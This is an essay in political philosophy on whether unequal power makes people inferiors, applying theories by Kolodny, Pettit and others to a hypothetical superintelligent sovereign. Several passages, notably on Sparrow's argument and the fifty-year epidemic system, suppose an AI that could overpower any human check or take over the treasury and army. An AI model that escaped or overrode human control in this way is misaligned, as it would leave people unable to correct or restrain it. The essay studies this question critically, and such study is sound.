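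Friendship is more demanding. Two spouses who care equally about each other's interests may still disagree about whether they owe their neighbor an invitation to a party, even if both would be happier without her. If one of them invites her anyway, it may not matter much. But if the same spouse gets his way every time, they no longer have a marriage of equals. Viehoff thinks this is true even if one partner has much better judgment and usually can't persuade the other in time. Letting the more reliable partner decide might be best overall, but it would make the relationship worse as a friendship. In a friendship, equal power is an ideal in its own right, so people lose something when they give it up, even for good reasons. Friends who disagree can keep their power equal by taking turns deciding or deferring to an impartial third party.

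Viehoff sees no reason in principle why fellow citizens could not relate to one another in this way. Friends decide together what their friendship will be like, and citizens can likewise decide together how to live, within the limits of justice. But the ideal applies only if citizens are committed to such a relationship, and political decisions affect people's lives so much that getting them right may often matter more than realizing the ideal. This is awkward for egalitarians, because a society can avoid castes, as every society ought to, without equal power, and many societies may not be enough like friendships for friendship's requirement of equal power to apply.

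The spouse who invites the neighbor overrides his partner's judgment rather than her interests. Judgment is central to James Lindley Wilson's *Democratic Equality* (2019). According to Ingham, Wilson holds that social equality requires people to share political authority equally, which they do when everyone's judgments get adequate consideration. Elected officials can meet this requirement even though they have more power than their constituents. Wilson's view explains why even well-governed people can have a complaint. A government that looked after my interests perfectly but never took my opinions about its policies seriously would be treating me like a child.

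### Arbitrary power

Ingham thinks that social equality requires people to have equal arbitrary power, not equal power in general. He measures a person's power by the difference that her choice can make to the probability of an outcome. Suppose A, B and C decide by majority vote whether to approve a proposal, and B and C are each equally likely to vote either way, independently of each other. If A votes for the proposal, it passes unless B and C both vote against it, so it has a 3/4 chance. If A votes against it, it passes only if B and C both vote for it, so it has a 1/4 chance. A's power is the difference between the two:

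P(approval if A votes for) − P(approval if A votes against) = 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2

Equal power in this sense is not enough for social equality. Ingham imagines armed racists outside a polling station who threaten to beat a man up if he votes. They will not stop him from casting his ballot, and officials will count it like any other, so his vote can affect the result as much as anyone's. But he is clearly not the social equal of people who can vote without fear.

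Equal power is not necessary either. In another of Ingham's cases, a workers' cooperative appoints a member as manager, who alone assigns tasks and fills vacancies. At the end of the year, reviewers judge her decisions by clear criteria that all the workers know, and she will lose her position and her membership if she has not followed them. Everyone therefore expects her to apply the criteria, even when she would rather give a coveted post to a friend. If the job brings no special pay or privileges, Ingham sees no reason to think she has a higher status than the others.

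Ingham calls power adequately constrained when the constraints on it lead everyone to expect that its holder will set aside her own feelings, interests, values and preferences. He calls all other power arbitrary, though not necessarily objectionable. He thinks voters in a democracy should have arbitrary power over who wins an election, because they should be free to vote for whomever they like for any reason, but they should all have the same amount of it. Officials should ideally have no arbitrary power.

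Arbitrary power raises a person's status because it gives other people reasons to please her. If the cooperative's review were lax, workers who wanted a promotion would flatter the manager and find out which skills she happened to like. Everyone would know about these incentives, and Ingham thinks her higher rank would come from this shared awareness. Good intentions do not remove the difference in rank. A lord might sincerely regard his servant as a friend and a moral equal, but he would still outrank the servant as long as their society gave people reasons to treat the two differently.

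This account fits ordinary experience in offices, where people can usually tell a boss they have to humor from one who just applies the rules. It also offers another explanation of why Viehoff's negotiator is not her tribe's superior. Nobody knew beforehand that she would have special power, so nobody had a reason to win her favor. Constraints can work even without accountability. Ingham imagines a judge with a lifetime appointment who answers to no one but cares enough about her reputation that everybody expects her to follow the law. He thinks she could be the social equal of the people whose cases she decides.

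### Social norms and hidden power

For Ingham, power affects rank only if people know about it. Han van Wietmarschen (2021), in *What is social hierarchy?*, argues that rank depends on shared norms instead. One social position is above another if following the norms means valuing the people in it more. If a hospital's norms expect surgeons to overrule nurses and put their own time before nurses' time, surgeons rank above nurses there, even if one surgeon loves her husband, who is a nurse, more than any of her colleagues. People can follow such norms without believing that the people above them are any better.

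Van Wietmarschen thinks authority can create a hierarchy of this kind, because people who recognize someone's authority to decide what others should do value her as someone capable of making such decisions. This is why sergeants rank above privates. He does not think force alone creates a hierarchy. Medieval peasants owed loyalty and deference to their own lords, but not to the foreign knights who raided their farmland, whom they saw only as people with the strength to hurt them. He also worries that if unequal power were enough, there would be hierarchies everywhere. He might have to count himself as below the president of Chile and above a factory worker in Japan.

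Kolodny can avoid this result by considering only ongoing relations within a society. But his view still differs from van Wietmarschen's when nobody recognizes that some people have more power. Suppose a secret group controls every election in a country. No norm requires anyone to value its members more, so on van Wietmarschen's view they do not rank above anyone. Kolodny defines power by what people can do, so on his view the members could be superiors whom nobody has noticed. Kolodny's view seems more plausible here, because a citizen who discovered the group after twenty years would probably not think that she had become its members' inferior only on the day she found out.

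Cox takes the opposite view. He thinks unequal power is objectionable because people can use it to extract deference from others. He imagines voting machines that count half the citizens' votes twice, without anyone knowing and without ever changing a result. Cox thinks these citizens still relate to one another as equals. He thinks this would be true even if a programmer told each favored voter about her extra vote, because the voter could not use it to demand deference without exposing the scheme.

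A second vote that never changes a result is a weak test because it gives its holders so little extra power. Cox also considers a secret society that controls the outcome, and agrees that its rule is objectionable. But a group in another country could rule the same way, so he doubts that the objection is about how members of one society relate to each other. This reply works only if foreign rule does not make people inferiors, and many people who have lived under colonial government would say it does.

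### Examinations and restricted voting

These accounts have different implications for the three systems of government, as the table below shows. Ingham himself draws the implications of his test, Wilson's test and Viehoff's ideal of a society without castes. The others are inferences, except that Anderson explicitly accepts accountable democratic government.

| Test | Representative democracy | Officials chosen by examination | Voting only for the competent |
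|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson: answerable office | Acceptable | Unacceptable if the highest officials answer to nobody | Unacceptable if officials answer to only some of the people they govern |
| Viehoff: no castes | Acceptable | Acceptable if people can see a suitable justification | Acceptable if people can see a suitable justification |
| Viehoff: friendship | Acceptable if elections give citizens equal influence | Regrettable, even if it gets better results | Regrettable, even if it gets better results |
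| Wilson: consideration of judgments | Acceptable | Acceptable if officials consider everyone's judgments | Acceptable if voters consider everyone's judgments |
| Ingham: equal arbitrary power | Acceptable to the extent that elections and norms constrain officials | Unacceptable unless something else constrains officials as well | Unacceptable |
| van Wietmarschen: norms of valuing | A hierarchy if norms require people to value officials more | A hierarchy if norms require people to value successful candidates more | A hierarchy if norms require people to value voters more |

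Van Wietmarschen describes what a hierarchy is but not which hierarchies are wrong, so his verdicts do not settle whether a government is acceptable.

Ingham objects that the last two systems pass Viehoff's and Wilson's tests. Bell's and Brennan's defenses of their systems are compatible with everyone's equal moral significance, which is all that Viehoff's ideal of a society without castes requires. With the right education, unelected officials or competent voters might also take everyone's judgments seriously, which would seem to satisfy Wilson. But Ingham thinks both systems intuitively undermine social equality even if the people in power have egalitarian motives.

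The charge is accurate about Viehoff, but he would accept most of it. He argues that the objection to castes cannot show that equal power is valuable for its own sake, and he turns to friendship to see whether anything else can. He also mentions a possible objection to unequal voting. If a society has a justification only when most of its citizens agree on it, restricted voting may lack one, because most may not agree that it benefits everyone equally. But Viehoff doubts that this much agreement is needed.

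Someone who fails the voting test might accept that her interests count as much as anyone's and still resent the official verdict that her judgment does not. Viehoff's test doesn't easily explain this resentment, because it covers only whether her interests and claims matter equally. But a low opinion of someone's judgment is not enough to make her an inferior, since, as Ingham points out, voters in a democracy also judge some candidates more competent than others. A better explanation may be that failing the test takes away a power that other citizens have, while a losing candidate can still vote in the next election.

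The charge against Wilson is less convincing. By Ingham's own description, Wilson requires people to share political authority equally, and it is not obvious that they share it if their rulers merely choose to listen to them. Wilson could reply that citizens must be able to insist on adequate consideration. He would then have to explain why only a vote could guarantee it, since petitions and public hearings might also force officials to consider what people think.

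Ingham's own test rules out examinations less clearly than his criticism of Viehoff and Wilson suggests. Restricted voting clearly fails the test, because some citizens have arbitrary power over elections and others have none. But laws, professional norms and concern for their reputations might constrain unelected officials, as reputation constrains the lifetime judge. Ingham initially claims to explain why a political meritocracy falls short even if its officials mean well. By the end of the article, he only conjectures that democracies constrain their top officials more effectively. The two claims are consistent, because good intentions don't constrain officials the way good institutions can. But a meritocracy that constrained its officials perfectly would also pass his test, so his case against examinations depends on how well different institutions work in practice.

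### A superintelligent sovereign with equal concern for everyone

The philosophers discussed here had human rulers in mind, so we can only infer what their tests imply about a superintelligent sovereign that gives equal weight to everyone's interests in every decision. The closest human case is one of Kolodny's, which Cox discusses. A class of ascetic warriors governs a society with perfect justice and gives up other advantages to offset any benefits of ruling. Kolodny thinks the warriors are obviously still a higher stratum. Cox suspects that people agree with him only because they assume everyone else would defer to the warriors.

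The sovereign could easily pass Viehoff's test for a society without castes. Citizens could justify its power, like the doctor's right of way, on the grounds that it benefits all of them and does not require anyone to matter more than anyone else. They would not have to understand the reasons for each decision, as long as they could see why the sovereign should be the one to make it. They would have a caste society only if they came to defend the sovereign's rule on the grounds that a superior mind matters more than theirs.

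A superintelligence could also pass Ingham's test, which is surprising given his criticism of Viehoff. Equal concern would not be enough, since the lord's good intentions were not. But if reliable constraints led everyone to expect that flattery could never change its decisions, nobody would have a reason to flatter it. Like Kolodny's Equal Influence, the test sets no minimum, so it would be met if no citizen had any arbitrary power over political decisions. Ingham admits this in principle, but adds that a representative democracy would not meet the test that way. His test therefore seems to allow a government in which citizens have no influence.

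In practice, the sovereign might still have arbitrary power. Equal concern does not settle how to weigh an old patient's remaining years against a young patient's, for example, so the answer might depend on the sovereign's own values. People would then have reason to study those values and adapt to them, like the workers who learned the skills their manager happened to like. If engineers could alter the sovereign, they would have arbitrary power that other citizens lacked.

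On van Wietmarschen's view, much would depend on the norms that developed around the sovereign. If people simply obeyed its orders, they could still value one another equally. But if they had to honor the people who interpreted its decisions or worked closely with it, those people would form a higher rank. Whether the sovereign itself could have a rank is less clear, because van Wietmarschen describes social positions as held by persons. If it could, and people had to treat it as the best judge of how they should live, its relation to them would resemble a sergeant's to privates.

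Anderson would have a stronger objection, because the sovereign's authority is not confined to a limited office and nobody can hold it to account. If elections served only to ensure that everyone's interests counted equally, the sovereign's equal concern might make them unnecessary. But if the people have to set public ends themselves, the sovereign cannot do it for them, however wise it is. A task-bound authority would do better on Anderson's test, because an elected government could set the goals of pandemic response, write rules for quarantine orders, and have officials review how the system applied them.

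Equal concern for people's interests does not guarantee that their judgments get the consideration Wilson requires. A superintelligence might know people's interests so well that it never needed to ask for their judgments. If it listened carefully and changed its plans whenever someone gave it a good reason, it might satisfy Wilson's requirement as Ingham interprets it. But citizens would not share political authority with it in any ordinary sense, since it could always reject what they said.

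On Viehoff's ideal of friendship, the sovereign is closer to an impartial third party than to the spouse with the better judgment, because it is not one of the citizens. Viehoff allows friends to defer to an impartial third party. If two spouses ask a counselor to settle their disagreement about the party, neither has more power than the other. But if the counselor also decided where they lived and how they raised their children, and they could never dismiss her, they would no longer be shaping their marriage together, even though they would still be each other's equals. Viehoff thinks equal power matters to friends because it lets them shape their relationship together. Citizens under a superintelligent sovereign would lose this kind of shared control, though it may still be wise to let the sovereign decide. If they handed over only pandemic response, they would still have most of their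 common life to decide for themselves.

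## The objection that unequal power is wrong whatever conditions it meets

The tests described so far allow some people to have much more power than others, as long as that power meets certain conditions. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, say that anyone who could interfere in your life at will is your master, even if he never does. Some anarchists object that Kolodny's conditions leave the main hierarchies of modern society much as they are. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied the republican objection to superintelligence.

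### Masters who leave people alone

Republicans take a slave's relation to his master (*dominus* in Latin) as their model of unfreedom. A slave with an indulgent master might do as he liked, but only because the master let him. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares this tradition with Kolodny's view. Pettit says an agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes at election time. The employer still dominates the worker, because the worker speaks with his permission.

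Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties. These are choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society and that everyone can make at the same time, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People need enough protection in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit calls this the eyeball test. The protection doesn't have to be total or come from the law. If a rich man would never use his money against his neighbors because they would all shun him, they may not also need a law to protect them.

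Good intentions do not provide this protection. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) discusses nineteenth-century husbands, who had wide discretion to use violence or physical restraint against their wives. A woman with a kind husband was better off than a woman with a cruel one, but her freedom still depended on his staying kind. Likewise, a ruler who behaves well still dominates people, because he still has the power to behave badly.

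Republicans still accept government because they think a state can interfere without dominating if citizens control it together, through elections, courts, protests and a constitution that stops officials from singling people out. Pettit's test is whether people who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, have good reason to put it down to bad luck rather than a hostile will. If a superintelligent sovereign built the prison, the neighbors might have excellent evidence that it meant them no harm, but this would be evidence about its character, and Pettit's test applies to a system of control that citizens share. Republicans therefore accept unequal power under some conditions, but a ruler cannot meet those conditions by good conduct alone.

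### Sparrow on friendly AI

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever took control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, meaning that it would care about human interests. Sparrow thinks this hope overlooks the power that a friendly machine would have. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply in the same journal, *AI & Society*, sets out the argument in numbered premises, which reduce to these:

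1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must have nothing that dominates them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Most people accept the first premise, and the second follows from the republican idea of freedom. Sparrow defends the third by arguing that people are free under someone else's power only if they can resist it. On his view, a friendly machine they could not resist would still be their master even if it interfered only in their interests, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.

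A friendly machine might instead ask people what they wanted and then find the best way to achieve it, like a civil service carrying out the decisions of a legislature. Sparrow thinks this suggestion has some merit but is not enough. He says power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must give citizens reasons they accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to check it, ultimately by overthrowing it. But the writers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, people could not check it even if it listened to everyone.

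Suppose a superintelligence's designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks the machine would still dominate people if it could harm them whenever it wanted to, and that only a machine that *could not* act against human interests would leave them free. He doubts anybody could build one, and he is unsure whether a machine with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, because it might misunderstand people's interests and be unable to correct the mistake.

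He adds that humans and a superintelligence would fail the eyeball test. Dogs and cats try to please their owners to get food, and people would have similar reasons to pander to a machine that might turn against them. Even people who weren't afraid would know that they survived only because the machine let them. Sparrow concludes that if AI research really might produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all.

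### Luck's reply

Luck asks whether the same argument would show that people should not want God to exist. He means a minimal God, at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine. Such a God would interfere only for good reasons, but humans could not control or overthrow him or meet him as equals. So if Sparrow is right about the machine, God would dominate them too. Yet many people, including some who don't believe in God, would still be glad if he existed.

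The comparison also casts doubt on Sparrow's remark about agency. A perfectly good God could not have immoral desires, but people do not usually conclude that he would lack agency. Luck observes that most of us could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun either. This seems right, though it does not resolve Sparrow's practical doubts about building such a machine.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people but rejects the first premise, at least if it means that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilization that might one day threaten them. If their superintelligence cannot act against human interests, they go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the humans in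 it have a master. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a master that would interfere only when it was right to do so. He also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

This is a reasonable defense of accepting a superintelligence's power, but it does not defend the equality of the people under it. Luck offers benefits that might outweigh the loss of freedom, but he does not claim that the loss itself would be smaller, as Kolodny does about tempering conditions. His stories also support giving a machine much less power than a sovereign has. A machine that could stop humans from committing atrocities would not need to set their taxes, and a parent's authority normally ends when the child grows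 up. Luck himself says he is not arguing that humans are too immature to govern themselves.

### Could everyone else combine against you?

Kolodny objects to republicanism itself. In *The Pecking Order*, he calls domination an "unstable amalgam" of two complaints, about invasion and inferiority, and argues that people could never escape domination. Pettit quotes and answers the main passages. Kolodny attributes two commitments to republicans. Will Universality is the view that any kind of will can dominate, including a collective or artificial one. Possibilism is the view that a will dominates you if it can encroach on you, however firmly it is disposed to restrain itself.

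Together these seem to lead to the absurd result that everyone else, as a group, always dominates you. Any group of people could agree to act together, and the group would then have a will. Will Universality implies that this will could dominate you, and Possibilism implies that it doesn't matter that the group has not formed and probably never will. Kolodny asks whether you would be encroached on if every other will, including corporate and artificial ones, willed it. It seems you would, since the police who might have protected you would be among your attackers. A constitution cannot prevent this, because whoever has the power to restrain the state could also lift the restraint and let the state attack you.

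Kolodny draws on a 2017 argument by Thomas Simpson that helps explain why republicans can't simply ignore groups that have not formed. As Lovett and Pettit reconstruct the argument, the people would have to resist a government that went rogue and abolished democracy. Working democracies seldom need such resistance, so nobody has organized it in advance. Republicans who rely on it anyway treat a group that does not yet exist as having a real power. But many other groups could form in the same way, including one that wanted to burn down your house.

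Pettit replies that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. It is possible *that* your neighbors will unite against you, but this doesn't mean there is already an agent *for* which attacking you is possible. Only such an agent would have power over you. Pettit adds that an agent has to know about its power. Suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you as a group if each knows that the others would back him up in telling you to get out. If none of them knows this, they don't dominate you yet, though they soon might. Citizens who check their government don't dominate you either, because they act together only through a few ready-made plans, such as elections. Drivers also act together when they follow the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists.

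This answer is convincing for strangers who have never thought of acting together. The requirement that a group know about its power before it can dominate is harder to accept. Kolodny objects that ignorance is hardly an external constraint on a group, and that its members are likely to discover their power. Pettit agrees that they are likely to discover it but says that the domination starts only when they do. On this view, people's freedom depends partly on whether their potential attackers have noticed their own power.

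The answer also creates a difficulty for Sparrow. Pettit writes that the people might come to have the power to go outside the constitution, not that they actually have it, and he needs this claim to avoid Simpson's conclusion. But then the citizens of an ordinary democracy may not have the power to overthrow their government, which Sparrow treats as the ultimate check on it.

### One agent stronger than everyone

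Kolodny's argument about combinations is much weaker against an agent that could overpower everybody alone. A superintelligence with that power would not have to find allies, agree on a plan with them and trust them to carry it out. It would already exist as an agent and would presumably know what it could do. Interference would be possible *for* it in Pettit's sense, so a republican can say that it dominates people without saying the same about every crowd that might gather.

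Even if unformed groups do dominate us, a superintelligence would differ from them in two ways. First, Luck notes that Pettit allows non-domination to come in degrees, and an agent that could act against you immediately dominates you more than billions of people who would first have to agree. Second, Kolodny argued that domination is inescapable, but people could escape domination by a superintelligence by not building it.

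A superintelligence might even protect each person from everyone else. If all other humans attacked you and the machine took your side, they would fail. If the machine opposed you as well, you would lose, but only because of the machine. It would replace countless possible masters with a single one. On Pettit's view this is a loss, because only the single master actually exists.

Sparrow can also repair his argument without claiming that citizens could overthrow an ordinary government whenever they liked. A prime minister who defies a court still depends on clerks, police officers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to help. A superintelligence that needed no human helpers would not face such refusals. Kolodny, by contrast, thinks that only natural persons can be anyone's superiors, so on his own view the machine that republicans would consider the clearest case of a master might not outrank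 anybody.

### Hierarchies larger than any office

In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere (2025) admires Kolodny's book and agrees that hierarchy is a moral problem in its own right, but he thinks Kolodny has no account of social structure. He distinguishes "meso-structural" hierarchies, such as institutions and their offices, from "macro-structural" ones, such as capitalism, patriarchy, white supremacy and the dominance of the state itself. He argues that Kolodny's secondary tempering factors address only offices, and don't fully succeed even there. He also argues that they do nothing about macro-structural hierarchies, against which people in the same position have collective complaints.

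A critic could use this distinction to challenge at least three of the conditions. Impersonal Justification compares an office with its alternatives while taking the background as given. A manager's office might pass because it makes production efficient in a capitalist economy, even if capitalism itself is what needs justifying. Least Discretion restrains the individual official. If a court clerk processes evictions exactly as the law prescribes, he exercises no discretion, but the tenants are just as dependent on landlords as a class. Under Equal Influence, a worker's vote counts as much as her employer's, but she still has to find some employer to work for.

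Kolodny could answer part of this. If workers really had as much influence as owners over the laws of property and employment, they could change the background too. His theory also covers advantages that one group's members have over another's, even when no official is involved. But having a good manager would not remove those advantages, so the critic is right that a society could have well-designed offices and still have a ruling class.

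Valliere thinks anarchists should be skeptical of all hierarchies but opposed only to the larger ones. He believes that further tempering factors from the anarchist tradition could make offices morally unobjectionable, but would turn the larger hierarchies into arrangements without ranks, which he calls "horizontalities". An authority limited to handling pandemics might therefore have some chance of satisfying him. A superintelligent sovereign would have much less chance, because it would be the most complete form of state imaginable.

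Alexandratos (2025), in *Anthropologies of Social Life and The Critique of Relations of Inferiority*, makes the related criticism that Kolodny's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because he tacitly treats people as separate individuals. Language, customs and values exist before any of us and help make us who we are. In a passage that Kolodny quotes, she says his tempering factors neglect the "material and symbolic frameworks" in which people relate to one another.

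In his replies, Kolodny says he never meant to deny that other people shape us or that love and friendship are among the greatest goods in life. His view is individualistic in another way, since he thinks a social structure is objectionable only if some individual has an objection to it on her own behalf. If some people have more opportunity than others to influence the frameworks, he thinks this is already an inequality of power, and the remedy is equal influence. If nobody has more influence than anyone else but the frameworks still favor some people, he thinks the remedy is to change them until they do not.

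This deals with most human cases, but a superintelligence that ran the schools and the media might fit neither description, because it could shape everyone's values without giving any human more influence or higher standing than another. Alexandratos describes social equality as an "equal possibility to participate" in transforming the social world. If this means people must have a real chance to take part, they could still complain about the superintelligence's control.

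### Muggers, employers and the unemployed

Icardi (2025) argues in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* that Kolodny's objections work against Pettit but not against all republicans. She relies on the account of domination in Gädeke (2019), which uses the case of a mugger with a gun in a park. It seems wrong to say that he dominates everyone he could shoot, but if he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination is no different from interference. On this account, as Icardi explains it, whether the mugger dominates depends on the society around him. If he has merely caught someone alone, and passers-by would stop him, his power is opportunistic and does not dominate. But a man who attacks a woman in a society whose norms already put women beneath men has robust power, and so dominates her. Unformed mobs do not have robust power, so the account no longer implies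 that domination is everywhere.

Kolodny replies that this is an account of inferiority under a republican name. On this account, exposure to someone's power is objectionable only if the power expresses a difference in status, which is close to his own view. He takes this as support for his claim that republicans have mixed up two complaints.

Icardi also argues that Kolodny overlooks people who have no particular superior. An unemployed person in a capitalist society has no boss, but she is already in a weaker position than employers. Kolodny answers that his account already covers such people, because a person can be an inferior without having a master, as in a caste system. He suggests that the people with more power might be a dominant group, but he finds it odd to say that they dominate her, because they may have no way of affecting her.

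They also disagree about Car Wash. Icardi thinks the employer makes an ordinary threat, because the employee could previously keep his job without washing the car and now he can't. Kolodny thinks she misrepresents the case, because in it the man had no claim to keep his job. Icardi's example of an exploitative offer is harder for both Pettit and Kolodny. An employer offers an unemployed man a job with terrible pay and conditions. The offer adds to the man's options, so Pettit can hardly call it interference. Icardi thinks Kolodny may have trouble with it too, because the encounter is brief and the man can refuse.

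On the structural account, the sovereign's power would be robust because laws and institutions would support it. Kolodny quotes Gädeke as saying that opportunistic power based only on an agent's own resources is not domination. If cleverness is such a resource, a superintelligence that could overpower everyone through its abilities alone might not dominate anybody until society gave it a role. This seems hard to believe, because its advantage would not disappear when other people turned up to help.

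Kolodny's replies also clarify how much he now requires of a ruler. He imagines two thresholds of unequal power, measured after allowing for the simpler tempering factors, such as limits on content and freedom to leave. Above the first, power must satisfy Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion, as a flight attendant's does. Above the second, equality higher up must also temper the power. He suggests that at least the highest levels of the state pass this second threshold and need Equal Influence, which settles a question his book left open.

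### What a ruler does and what it could do

Kolodny complains that republicans worry about "some counterfactual world" when they should worry about how people treat one another in the actual one. But he agrees that power consists partly in what someone can do. They disagree about what must be added to unequal power before it makes anyone an inferior. According to the passages Pettit quotes, a more powerful person makes a weaker one his inferior if he exercises his power, if he endorses it (for example, by accepting gifts meant to placate him), or if the weaker person submits by feeling afraid, or grateful that he has not used it.

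Pettit infers that either person could end the inferiority alone. A husband could refuse to use or endorse the power that the law gives him, or his wife could treat it with indifference. Pettit thinks this gives the law too little importance and lets people blame the weak for their own subordination. But any one of the three conditions is enough for inferiority. A wife is still her husband's inferior if she defies him but he uses his power, or if he regrets his power but she fears him. Kolodny could add that such a law ranks men above women whatever happens in one household. Pettit is right, though, that if a powerful person holds back and nobody fears him, Kolodny may find no inferiority where a republican still finds domination. Icardi mentions a standard example, a gentle giant who could control a whole community but goes to live alone on a nearby hill. Republicans generally think he dominates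 the community, and Kolodny denies that he makes its members inferiors.

Unlike the giant, who leaves people alone, rulers have to use their power, so Kolodny requires them to meet further conditions. Pettit asks whether a constitution must force officials to meet these conditions or whether officials could simply choose to. He finds the book unclear but thinks it leans toward the second reading, because Kolodny says that Equal Influence can rest on people's disposition to respect it. If so, a lord might become his tenants' equal by deciding to act like a conscientious magistrate, and stop being their equal by changing his mind, though most people would probably say he had been their lord all along.

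On the other hand, every constitution depends on people being willing to uphold it. Judges have to be willing to rule against the government, and soldiers to disobey it. A constitutional ruler differs from the lord in that many other people would have to change their minds before he could do as he pleased.

Suppose two systems have each managed epidemics for fifty years, issuing the same orders and never exceeding their authority. People would have stopped the first if it had tried to overstep. The second could have taken over the treasury and the army at any time, but it never wanted to. If a ruler's actual conduct determines whether its subjects are inferiors, people have the same standing under both systems. If what the ruler could do determines this, people under the second have had a master for fifty years, even though they never noticed.

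## Impersonal justification when the ruler is not a person

Calling the second system a master assumes that a machine can be one. Kolodny seems to rule this out, because he holds that a person can be inferior only to another natural person. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he argues for this restriction partly on the ground that inferiority is a ranking, and things from entirely different moral categories do not belong in the same ranking. He therefore thinks nobody can be the inferior of the Roman Catholic Church or of a force of nature.

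Kolodny agrees that artificial agents can wrong people, either by invading them or by leaving them worse off than they have a right to be. By stipulation, a superintelligent sovereign does neither. If it also cannot outrank anyone, its subjects seem to have no remaining complaint. In his replies to critics, Kolodny remarks that a solitary hermit has no master. Everyone living under the sovereign would likewise have no master, as far as their government was concerned.

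### A flood, a company or a person

Both of the imagined systems issue commands that people generally obey, and a citizen could give either one a reason to change its decision. A flood does not command people or respond to reasons, and nobody is inferior to it, even if it keeps them out of their home for a year. A superintelligence might affect people as impersonally as the weather does, wanting nothing from them and paying no attention to what they thought of it. None of Kolodny's conditions would then apply to it, since there would be no superior whose power they could temper. People could complain only about the humans who had let it loose, as they might complain about engineers who neglected a dam.

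A superintelligence has more in common with a company or a state, which also gives orders and pursues purposes that outlast any particular employee. If it ran pandemic response under a charter, most people would probably think of it as an agency. On this view, the people it governs could not be inferior to the system itself, but they might be inferior to the humans behind it. Kolodny says in a footnote that when a family collectively owns a slave, the slave can be the inferior of each family member, because each has power over him through belonging to the family. The conditions would then apply to the system's owners and engineers. The comparison fails if there are no such humans, because a superintelligence could go on issuing quarantine orders without them, while a company can do nothing without its employees.

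The case for treating a superintelligence as a person starts from Kolodny's reason for the restriction to natural persons, which is that churches and states are in a different moral category from individuals. "Natural person" is a legal term that distinguishes an individual human being from a corporation, and it was not designed to settle the status of manufactured minds. There could be individuals who are not human. If an intelligent alien settled among us and began giving orders, we could sensibly ask whether it had become our superior. An AI might belong in the same category if it had a point of view and aims of its own and people could treat it well or badly. The conditions would then apply to it as they do to a human ruler. Its own projects could not justify its power, although if its interests mattered morally, they would count as much as anyone else's in working out what was good for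 everybody.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman gives a different reason for doubting that an AI could be a superior. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has analyzed everything ever digitized and governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. He writes that it is not a human person or anyone with whom we have ongoing social relations. Unlike a dictator, it would not live among us and enjoy social privileges because of its power. He therefore suspects that people who defend democracy on grounds of social equality may have no argument against its rule.

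Lechterman is right about the privileges, and their absence would remove much of what people resent in aristocrats. He is less convincing about ongoing relations. Someone who took orders from the algocrat all her life would have a longer relationship with it than with most of her neighbors. An emperor who never leaves his palace also has no social life with his subjects, but he still outranks them.

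Which comparison fits best depends on the system, and especially on whether humans control it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that if an AI only applies rules that someone else programmed, or if its designers or users effectively control it, those people hold the power. But if its behavior comes from its own learning, and it works too quickly and on too large a scale for them to control, the system itself may hold the power. Roughly, Lazar thinks an agent very likely has power over you if it can substantially affect you, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible.

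Lazar's test can show where to look for a superior, but it cannot show that a machine is one, because having power is not the same as having a rank. If humans effectively control the system, Kolodny's conditions apply to them. If nobody does, either the conditions apply to the machine or they do not apply at all.

### An office with nobody in it

Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion can never completely separate an office from the human who holds it, but replacing the human with a machine might, because the office would then have no occupant.

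Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, defend a version of this idea for legal administration by systems that replace human discretion, such as cameras that ticket drivers who run red lights and algorithms that decide on bail. A human official can deliberately misread a rule to serve her own ends. An automated system may interpret the rule badly, but according to Sparks and Jayaram it can't do so in bad faith, since it has no other ends to serve. Its designers can also restrict it to a list of acceptable factors much more reliably than anyone can restrict a human being, such as an immigration officer who will still hear an applicant's accent after being told to ignore it.

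Sparks and Jayaram find further support in Kolodny's earlier work on democracy. He distinguished procedures in which everyone has some influence, such as a vote, from procedures that are "merely equal", such as a lottery, in which everyone has the same influence because nobody has any. A faction can capture a vote but not a fair lottery. Kolodny also wrote favorably about inherited laws. Nobody has ongoing social relations with the dead, so living under their laws does not make them our superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think an automated system has the same advantage and, unlike the dead, can also enforce the law and decide cases.

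Suppose a task-bound authority replaces the commissioner who decides who gets a scarce vaccine first. It has no relatives on the waiting list and no career to consider. If nobody can be inferior to a machine, then allocation by machine, like allocation by lottery, is more equal than allocation by a human commissioner. The commissioner's office would therefore fail Kolodny's test as soon as the machine did her job equally well.

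So Impersonal Justification would allow AI officials and also count against human ones, and the same reasoning would extend to judges and ministers once machines could match them. That would be a strange result for a condition meant to protect people from their rulers. Kolodny could answer that it is only one condition and that people also need equal influence over the power they live under. But Equal Influence sets no minimum level of influence, so this answer would need a further argument that people must have some.

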